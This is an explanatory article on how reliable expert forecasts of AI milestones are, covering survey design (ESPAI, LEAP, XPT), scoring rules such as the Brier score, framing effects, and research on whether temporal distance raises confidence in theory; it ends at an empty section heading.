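# How reliable expert forecasts of AI milestones are, and how far they depend on theory

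## What a milestone forecast states and how it is scored

A forecast of an AI milestone is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated capability. The capability may be as narrow as a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) or as broad as every task that people now do for pay. Researchers have surveyed AI specialists about such dates since at least 2009, and many more forecasts now come from forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and mathematical models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, found that the dates estimated by surveys, markets and models have all moved earlier in recent years, but that none of these methods has a track record on the largest milestones.

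How far to trust a milestone forecast depends partly on how past forecasts turned out and partly on where the forecaster's confidence comes from. That confidence may rest on measurements or on an untested general theory of how minds or technologies develop. To examine either factor, one needs to know exactly what the forecaster has committed to and what would count as a good forecast.

### A probability for every date

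A forecaster who does not know when a milestone will arrive can still assign probabilities to the possible dates. For example, a researcher might give a 10% chance that AI will be able to install the electrical wiring in a house by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2040, and 90% by the end of 2070. This implies a 40% chance of arrival from 2031 to 2040, 40% from 2041 to 2070, and 10% later or never. The median is 2040, but the researcher gives only about 4% to that particular year, so the median alone can be mistaken for a prediction that wiring robots will appear in 2040.

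A large set of forecasts in this form comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023 among people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Half of them named the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

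A gamma curve always climbs to 100% eventually, so this method cannot represent the view that a milestone will never arrive. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) allows for that view. The Forecasting Research Institute has run the panel since mid-2025, putting repeated rounds of questions to more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, to 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and to members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a spring 2026 question on the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of their labour. The institute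 also asked for the date, assuming the panel does agree.

The median expert gave 80% to the agreement and, on that assumption, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. It would be easy to read 2050 as the year by which the experts give AGI an even chance, but it is not. Multiplying by 0.8 gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even chance falls somewhere in the 2050s or early 2060s. (The sum is rough, because the medians for the two questions may belong to different people.)

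The shape of a spread can also reflect a question's rules more than the forecaster's opinion about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives the probability that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, as 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The jump after 2027 comes largely from a rule of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which recognises a solution only at least two years after publication, so a proof published in 2026 cannot count before 2028.

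### Who makes the forecasts

Domain experts, people with professional knowledge of the subject, are the natural first choice, but Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces at work. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but are not usually AI experts, and their records come mostly from questions about world politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and collaborators gave that name to the most accurate 2% of participants in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, and the company Good Judgment Inc now certifies others. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis yet for deciding how much weight to give each kind of expertise when forecasting AGI.

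In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have known answers. The next batch is due in 2030.

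Studies usually compare forecasters with members of the public and with two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. A forecaster who cannot beat these baselines adds little. The newest comparison is with AI systems. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on world events, in September 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference in performance between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots.

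### Calibration and what it leaves out

A question resolves when its answer becomes known, and forecasts on it can be scored only then. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% probability should happen. A single forecast can't be well or poorly calibrated, because calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts.

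Calibration differs from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Hindustan Times cites a study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell the two kinds of event apart 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Confidence differs from both calibration and discrimination. It is how close a forecaster's probabilities are to 0% or 100%, so it can be measured before any question resolves. A forecaster who gives 99% to every event is extremely confident, even if few of the events happen.

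"Accuracy" is the least precise of these terms. It ordinarily means overall closeness to the truth, but some studies use it for the share of questions on which the forecaster gave the correct outcome a probability above 50%. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) advise against relying on this measure in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. It scores 51% and 99% the same, so a forecaster who believes an outcome is 60% likely can claim certainty without risking a lower score.

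Paleka and colleagues also give an example in which calibration alone misleads. One of a hundred cardinals in a conclave will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred succeeds, but the forecast doesn't help anyone tell who is more likely to win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecast is more useful but less well calibrated, because one in five front-runners succeeded rather than the stated one in ten. A score therefore needs to take account of both calibration and how informative the forecast is.

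### The Brier score, the logarithmic score and Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score of a single forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. In the conclave example, the informed forecaster scores 0.0085 and the uninformative one 0.0099, so the informed forecaster correctly gets the better score.

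Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Only honest reporting therefore minimizes the expected score, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

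The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its formula is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is again zero, and worse forecasts get larger negative numbers. The choice between the two rules matters most when a milestone arrives that nearly everybody thought unlikely. If one forecaster gave it 10% and another 1%, their Brier scores are similar, at 0.81 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores (with natural logarithms) are −2.3 and −4.6. A forecaster who had called it impossible would get a Brier score of 1 and a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

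A bare average does not show what a forecaster did wrong. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that do. One first groups the forecasts by stated probability. Miscalibration is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over the groups in proportion to their size. Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, averaged in the same way. Base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall share of events that happened; it depends on the questions alone, and is largest when half of them come true. Then:

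Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

(Murphy's own terms were reliability, resolution and uncertainty. "Resolution" in that sense has nothing to do with a question resolving.)

If a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date and five arrive, those five each score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the other five each score (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, so the average is 0.34. All ten forecasts fall in one group, with a stated probability of 20% and an actual share of 50%, so miscalibration is (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09. Discrimination is zero because the forecaster gave every milestone the same probability. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which added to the miscalibration of 0.09 gives the average score of 0.34. Other forecasts for the same ten milestones score as follows.

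| Forecast for the ten milestones | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for all | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 50% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% for the five that arrive, 10% for the rest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% for the five that arrive, 10% for the rest | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The two middle rows have the same score for different reasons. The forecaster who answered 50% throughout did not distinguish the milestones that arrived from those that did not. The one who answered 30% and 10% separated them perfectly but gave far too low a probability to those that arrived. A reader can correct forecasts that put AI milestones in the right order but too late by moving all the dates earlier, but no such adjustment will help if specialists cannot tell near milestones from distant ones.

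The decomposition is less reliable for short records. When forecasters use many different probabilities, the analyst has to group them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and the results depend on where the edges fall. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) notes that small changes to the bins can drastically change how well calibrated the forecasts appear, though less so in large datasets. Thirty-eight questions spread over ten bins leave about four in each. In a newer method, described in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), an algorithm sets the bins instead of the analyst. It orders the forecasts by stated probability and merges neighbouring groups until the observed frequency never falls as the stated probability rises.

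Brier scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 toss-up questions and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but does no better than chance on the toss-ups averages about 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves on the toss-ups from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1, which is a better score. A forecaster who is very good at predicting improbable breakthroughs could therefore look mediocre on such a test.

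Even a perfectly designed score needs many questions to tell a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is because each question yields only a yes or no. If the true probability is 70%, the better forecaster's expected advantage on the Brier score is 0.01 per question, while the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.09. The advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 questions, assuming the questions are independent.

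### Ten milestones are not ten tests

AI milestones are rarely independent, because faster hardware or a better training method helps systems in mathematics, programming and reading at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute scored four AI outcomes in the XPT: results on three language-model benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is hard to treat these as four independent tests.

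The forecaster discussed earlier gave ten milestones a 20% chance each, and five arrived. If the milestones were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see five or more arrive only about 3% of the time, so the result would be strong evidence against the forecast. But suppose all ten depend on one hidden factor, the speed of AI progress. There is a 25% chance that progress is fast, in which case each milestone has a 65% chance of arriving, and a 75% chance that it is slow, in which case each has a 5% chance. The average is still 20%, so the forecaster is as well calibrated as before, but the chance of five or more arrivals is now about 23%. Under these assumptions, the ten questions provide roughly as much information as two independent ones.

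When question outcomes are correlated, honest reporting still gives the best expected Brier score on each question, but the total depends far more on luck, and contests can reward people for exploiting that. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2024 facing many questions about American policy in 2025. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners of the presidential election. A forecaster who wants to finish first should pick one winner and answer every question as if that result were certain, which fails badly about half the time and otherwise does very well. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to structuring answers in a similar way. On AI questions, a forecaster can make the same gamble by assuming fast progress (or slow progress) throughout, and one correct guess about the pace can then look like skill on a dozen questions. Paleka and colleagues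 recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with forecasts made at different times, so that no single hidden factor determines the overall result.

### Questions that can resolve early only as a yes

A question with a deadline, such as whether AI will do a certain thing by 2040, resolves as yes as soon as the thing happens, but it cannot resolve as no until 2040 is over. If it resolves early, the answer must therefore be yes. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a visitor from 2035 who asks for a prediction of whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor can already score the prediction, the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found this effect in real datasets, including one in which at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had already resolved.

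For AI milestones, the effect makes forecasts look too slow even when they are accurate. A forecaster might give each of 100 milestones a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2040, and be exactly right about both frequencies. At the end of 2026, 15 milestones have arrived, so 15 of the "by 2040" questions have resolved, all as yes. The forecaster gave each of them only 50%, so an analyst who looks only at resolved questions would think AI had progressed faster than forecast. That analysis leaves out the 85 milestones that have not arrived, because their questions are still open.

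The remedy is to score every milestone at the same date, including those that have not arrived. In this example, the forecaster gave a 15% chance for 2026 and 15 of the 100 milestones arrived, so the apparent error disappears. This works only if the forecaster stated a probability for the earlier date or, as in ESPAI, a fitted curve supplies one. If the forecaster gave only a probability for 2040, the forecast cannot be scored fairly until then. Questions about whether something will last have the opposite bias. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", another example from Paleka and colleagues, could resolve early only as a no.

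### Milestones that happen once

HLMI, as the survey defined it, will arrive once or not at all. If it arrives in 2035, that will not show whether a researcher who said "50% by 2047" was well calibrated, because there is no group of similar events whose frequency can be compared with the 50%. A single outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. If one gave HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gave it 4%, its arrival by then would favour the first by ten to one, while its absence would favour the second by only 96 to 60. Forecasters who expect a late date can therefore go for years without strong evidence for or against them.

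Evidence about calibration on such a milestone has to come from other questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first ESPAI, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017)

[Correction: the paragraph just above breaks off in a garbled sentence with a repeated title. This replaces that paragraph.]

Evidence about calibration on such a milestone has to come from other questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first ESPAI, noted that respondents expected many of the narrower milestones within a decade, so the outcomes would show how reliable individual experts had been. That decade has now passed, but using the results to judge forecasts of HLMI still requires assuming that skill carries over from one kind of question to the other. Sarma and colleagues doubt that it necessarily does. A forecaster may be well calibrated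 on whether a system will pass 90% on a named benchmark by next year, and poorly calibrated on when machines will match people in general. The forecaster learns the benchmark result within months and can adjust, but gets no such correction on HLMI before it happens.

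## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Elicitation is the process of getting people to state their beliefs as probabilities or dates. Small changes to it can move forecasts of AI milestones by decades. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, AI researchers from a single pool gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all work by about 2040, 2057 or 2116, depending on which version of the question they happened to receive. To learn what experts believe from such a date, readers have to work out how much the question influenced it.

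### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

As described earlier, ESPAI asked half of its respondents for the years that matched given probabilities, and the other half for the probabilities that matched given years. These are the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years versions of the timing questions. AI Impacts assigned people to them at random, and each person kept the same version for the whole survey. (For HLMI the longest period in the fixed-years version was 40 years instead of 50, a slip from an earlier round that Grace and colleagues kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

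In these questions, a task counts as "feasible" once one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not any laboratory chooses to. This definition keeps business decisions out of the forecast but makes the forecast harder to score, because a task that nobody has tried to automate may already be feasible.

The two versions should give the same result, since they ask about the same probability curve. Someone who names 2040 as the year with a 50% chance should also give at least 50% to 2043. But for HLMI, Grace and colleagues found that the average curve reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group and after 34 years in the fixed-years group. The first group therefore put the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 20 years above 50% on average, while the second put it below 50%. About 1,700 people answered, and each received one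 of the versions at random, so it is very unlikely that the two groups simply held different opinions.

The fixed-years version also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The combined date of 2047 therefore falls between the two groups' answers.

The gap may arise because the numbers in each version influence the answers. Unsure respondents might give middling probabilities to whatever years they see, which would stretch the fitted curve. Respondents asked to name a year for 90% might choose one within their own lifetime. ESPAI did not test this explanation.

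Grace and colleagues treat such framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. If a seemingly trivial change to a question moves the average answer a long way, even the average is a poor guide. A larger sample would reduce random error but not the effect of the wording. Only 7.6% of respondents reported having thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, so many of the others probably worked out an answer on the spot. Comparisons between survey rounds are less affected, because any bias that stays constant from one round to the next cancels out.

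### Every task and every occupation

The same survey produced a much larger gap than the one between 17 and 34 years. Some respondents answered the question about HLMI, which concerns every task. A smaller group of 774 answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), which requires that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about feasibility rather than adoption, and both exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

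The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, 69 years later, although the two events are nearly the same. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do the surgeon's job too. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or only slightly later. The 50% dates were more than sixty years apart in all three rounds, so the gap isn't a fluke of one sample. The 10% dates were much closer together, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

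Grace and colleagues say that they do not know the cause. If respondents took HLMI and FAOL to be the same event, the gap is purely an effect of wording. But the two sets of questions also differ in other ways:

- Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents to the FAOL question may have allowed for wars or other disasters, though they would have to expect very serious disruption for this alone to add 69 years.
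- Before the FAOL question, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs, and especially about the hardest one, may have made full automation seem further away.
- The word "occupation" may bring physical work to mind more than "task" does.
- Some people may have pictured machines actually replacing workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

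Grace and colleagues also report which jobs respondents named as the last to be automated, and their answers are some evidence against the explanation about physical work. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts and media with 39. Apart from some of the healthcare jobs, these are not mainly manual occupations. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because the two sets of questions differ in all these respects at once. A researcher would have to change one feature at a time, for example by asking about FAOL without the list of jobs.

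The same survey also asked respondents to estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues extended that rate forward and got a median of 19 years to human level, which is much closer to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. This is only weak support for the earlier date, since the projection covers single areas rather than all work and assumes that progress does not speed up.

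### The dispute over "rapid progress"

The Forecasting Research Institute published a figure from the first wave of LEAP that did not answer the question it had asked the experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. The institute's post announcing the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, also presented the figure as a probability.

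The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for the general level of AI progress. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard pointed out that the answers are predictions of vote shares, not the probability of each scenario. Bouchard compared them to an election forecast. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote might have a 70% or a 90% chance of winning, and nobody can tell which from the vote share alone.

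In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), the pseudonymous writer titotal used invented numbers to show how much the reading of a question matters. In one example, an expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress answers 23% if the survey asks for that probability.

Now suppose that the survey asks how likely it is that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. The expert has to allow for the panel getting it wrong. In titotal's example, the expert thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it if progress is not. The answer is then

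0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 36%

Nearly half of this comes from the possibility that the panel will choose "rapid" by mistake. Even if the panel is only 10% likely to be wrong in either case, the answer is 28%, which still overstates the expert's belief.

The survey in fact asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid". Suppose that there are 57 panelists, and that the expert expects 49 of them to choose it if progress is rapid and 11 if it is not. (At one point titotal gives the second number as 13, but 11 is the one that fits the published result.) The average, weighted by the expert's probabilities, is

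0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11 ≈ 20 panelists, or 35%

The institute scores predictions by squared error, so that average is the best answer. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be the median outcome, which is 11 panelists, or about 20%. The same belief can therefore lead to an answer of 20%, 23%, 28%, 35% or 36%.

The same calculation can be run backwards from the published 23% share for "rapid". An expert who predicted that share and expected the panel to behave as in titotal's example would personally give rapid progress only about a 6% chance. So an expert who understood the question could have answered 23% while believing the chance was very different. The 6% is not an estimate of what the experts believed, because the example's numbers about the panel are invented and many respondents probably did not reason this way.

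titotal thinks that many people answered a simpler question than the one in front of them. The descriptions of the scenarios took up most of three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what the survey was asking for. David Mathers, one of the forecasters who took part, admitted in a comment on Bouchard's post that he had misread the question. Members of the public answered it too.

The institute asked in this way because it wants to know how accurate its panelists are, and people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. Letting the panel decide by a later vote gives the question a definite answer, so the institute can reward people for predicting it well. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind LEAP, gave titotal another reason for the wording. Even a panelist determined to call progress rapid whatever happens can usefully predict what the rest of the panel will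 say.

titotal accepts that some questions need to be scoreable, but replies that a single question cannot separate a view about AI from a view about the panel. A prediction that half the panel will choose "rapid" could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is an even bet and trusts the panel to recognise it. It could also come from someone who thinks the panelists will choose at random. The predicted share equals the forecaster's probability of rapid progress only in special cases, such as when the forecaster expects a unanimous and correct panel. But if everyone is going to agree about what happened, there is much less need for a vote to settle it.

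In early December 2025 the institute corrected the white paper and the announcement. The white paper now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agrees that a fault in one of 18 questions does not discredit the rest. The correction makes the report accurate about what the institute asked, but it can't show how respondents understood the question. The Forecasting Research Institute again relied on the panel's later judgement in the spring 2026 question about AGI described earlier, but this time it asked for the probability that most panelists would agree. The answer is a probability, though it still mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel.

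The correction does not address Bouchard's other objection, that the survey offered no scenario slower than "slow". The slow scenario already included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Respondents may treat the lowest option as a floor and adjust their expectations upwards. One of the white paper's authors replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too, and that longer lists of scenarios tire respondents and make their answers worse. The author also said that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived, whereas Bouchard considered it close to AGI. Evidently, two people can disagree about whether the same detailed description fits the present or a distant future, and their forecasts will then differ even if they expect the same things to happen.

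### Percentages and "1 in X"

The answer scale can matter even more than the wording of the question. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten known probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2), through being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), to a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

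The first of these changes is a factor of 750,000. However, the follow-up changed both the scale and the examples, so the result doesn't show the effect of either alone. Several of the examples were very improbable events, which may have led people to think of large values of X. The scale also favours low probabilities, because someone who enters whole numbers can't express any probability between 50% and 100%.

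Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to the wording of a question. On a percentage scale, everything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 15 million lies within the bottom percentage point, and a person who thinks in whole numbers can choose only 0% or 1%. On a "1 in X" scale, the same range covers most of the numbers that come to mind. Wording affects estimates near 50% much less, since "1 in 2" is as natural an answer as "50%".

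Experience does little to correct the error, because someone who gives 1% to events with a true chance of 1 in 10,000 would almost never see one happen at either probability. The Brier score barely penalizes the mistake. By the formula given earlier, the expected penalty is (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001 per question, although the stated probability is a hundred times too high. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also cite slow feedback on accuracy as a reason ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly. The same problem affects forecasts of whether a distant milestone will arrive within the next year or two, because those probabilities are usually small as well.

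ESPAI's respondents gave median probabilities of 5% or 10% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. In *FAQ*, a 2025 defence of the survey's methods, Katja Grace thinks it unlikely that they meant something far smaller. A person whose real estimate is 0.0001% and who wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave figures well above 10%, which can hardly have been meant as tiny probabilities. Those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had had more time to compare the risk with other rare events, yet they gave similar or slightly higher probabilities than those who had not. Grace adds that she knows of only one observation of the effect, and that the lower answers may not be more reliable.

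These arguments work well against the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind and rounded it up. They are weaker if respondents had no number in mind and only wanted to say "unlikely", because both 5% on one scale and 1 in a million on the other sound unlikely. Training in mathematics may partly protect AI researchers from this effect, as Grace and colleagues suggest, but the follow-up tested members of the public, so it cannot show by how much.

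### What good elicitation involves

Testing questions before a survey helps, but it does not remove these effects. AI Impacts asked test respondents to think aloud as they answered, to learn how they understood each question, and the gap between HLMI and FAOL still appeared in every round. The surest way to find out whether wording matters is to give different versions to random groups, as ESPAI does. A survey that asked only about HLMI would have produced a single date with a narrow margin of error, without showing how far another wording could move it. When the versions disagree, readers need to see each result as well as the average. A white paper author who replied to Bouchard said that LEAP also includes tests of framing.

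Clear criteria make forecasters less likely to disagree about what they are forecasting. In LEAP's scenarios, a capability counts as achieved only if a system can do the work about as reliably as a 2025 professional and costs no more than the professional's pay. But a long description can also distract people from the question, as probably happened with "rapid progress". A question about a published number, such as national electricity demand, avoids both problems, though the answers are less informative about AI in general.

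Researchers can also check whether answers are consistent. In ESPAI, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a lower chance of reaching a milestone within 20 years than within 10. This is impossible, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers. Other contradictions appear only between groups. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists three wordings of the extinction question. The median was 5% when the question was about AI advances causing the catastrophe, but 10% when it was about a human failure to control AI causing it. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people saw each wording, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the two medians can't both be right. A comment headed *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests checking how the XPT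 results change without the people who handle small probabilities badly.

When a survey uses a scoreable substitute for the real question, titotal recommends asking both. A panelist would first give the probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress, then the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice, and finally, for each scenario, the share of the panel likely to choose it if it happens. The first answer states the panelist's belief, and the institute can score the predictions about the panel in 2030. titotal would drop one of the later questions if the full set were too long. The answers would also expose misreadings. In titotal's example, the expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should predict that 35% of the panel will choose it. If the expert also writes 23% for the panel, the researcher has good reason to suspect a misreading.

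## Whether distance in time makes people trust theory more

In experiments from 2006, people were more confident in a prediction that followed from a theory when the predicted event was further in the future. If AI forecasters behave the same way, part of their confidence in a theory's predictions about milestones decades away comes from the distance alone, and they will be most confident in these predictions even though they are the hardest to check. However, the experiments grew out of a broader psychological theory, and larger studies have since found that its central effect is much smaller than psychologists first reported, or absent.

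### Construal-level theory

According to construal-level theory, people form more abstract mental pictures, or construals, of things that seem further away. For example, a person can think of locking a door concretely, as putting a key in the lock, or more abstractly, as making the house secure. The distance can be in time, in space, in social closeness (a stranger is more distant than a friend), or in likelihood (an improbable event seems remote from real life).

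In *Temporal Construal* (2003), the psychologists Trope and Liberman suggest that people learn from experience to think about distant events in general terms, because details such as where an event will happen and what else is going on that day usually become clear only when it is close. The habit persists even when people know just as much about a distant event as about a near one. In one study, students planned to spend 81.5 hours on a list of activities during a week a year away, but only 67.5 hours during the coming week. When the week was far off, they apparently forgot that the activities would compete for their time.

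The distant future is harder to predict, so people should be less confident about it. But people often doubt a prediction because of the details of the situation, and an abstract picture leaves those out. A student who knows a lot of history and thinks of next year's exam simply as a history test may not consider a bad night's sleep or an awkward set of questions. Trope and Liberman conclude that people may be as confident about distant events as about near ones, or even more so, and are therefore more likely to be overconfident about the distant ones.

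Their early evidence came from predictions about other people. A few months before Israel withdrew from Lebanon in 2000, students at Tel Aviv University read an essay in favour of withdrawal. The researchers told some students that the writer was expressing a personal opinion, and others that the writer had been instructed to argue for that side. The students then estimated how likely the writer was to support withdrawal in other ways, such as attending a rally, either the next day or a year later. Students who knew about the instructions gave more moderate estimates for the next day, which makes sense because an essay written to order is weak evidence of its author's views. The instructions made little or no difference to estimates for a year later, so students who knew about them were more confident about what the writer would do in a year than about what the writer would do the next day.

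### The experiments of 2006

*Predicting the Near and Distant Future* (Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope, 2006) extended this work to predictions based on scientific theories. A 2010 review by Trope and Liberman describes the procedure. The participants in Study 1 were advanced psychology students, who imagined repeating classic experiments from their field. In one experiment, set either the next day or a year later, they would give a university class a list of words to memorise, move some of the class to a different room, and test everyone's memory. The participants estimated the chance that those who stayed in the original room would do better on average. The theory behind the experiment implies that they should, because people remember things more easily in the place where they learned them.

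Participants were more confident that the experiment would work if it was a year away than if it was the next day, especially when the researchers had reminded them of the theory. The same pattern appeared with classic findings from social, cognitive and developmental psychology.

The date makes no obvious difference to whether such an experiment will succeed, so the average estimate in at least one group must have been wrong. The study can't show whether the students who imagined next year were overconfident or those who imagined the next day worried too much about what could go wrong in a classroom. Trope and Liberman point out that research on prediction errors usually compares predictions with outcomes, whereas theirs compares predictions about distant events with predictions about near ones. Study 1 is therefore evidence about how confident the students were, not how well calibrated.

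Studies 2 to 4 asked people to predict their own test results. In some of them, participants expected a general knowledge quiz either that day or two months later. The questions were the same, but some participants expected a harder format, either open-ended questions instead of multiple-choice ones or four possible answers instead of two. Format matters a great deal, since a person who knows nothing can expect to guess half the answers correctly with two options but only a quarter with four. The harder format lowered people's confidence, as it should, when the quiz was the same day, but not when it was two months away. For the later quiz, participants relied instead on how much they thought they knew about the subject.

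AI milestones have details of this kind too, such as the Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait before it recognises a solution. A forecaster who thought only about how good AI is becoming at mathematics would overlook this wait.

The 2006 results have two simpler possible explanations. The first is that people are generally more optimistic about distant events, as earlier research had found, which could raise their confidence even if they relied no more on theory. Trope and Liberman reply that general optimism should have affected expectations for both the hard and easy quiz formats, but distance made people more optimistic only about the hard one. The second is that people think less carefully about distant events. But careless people should neglect every kind of information, and these participants gave more weight to their beliefs about their own knowledge when the quiz was distant.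 These replies are reasonable, though they depend on data from the same few researchers who proposed the theory.

### From memory tests to machine intelligence

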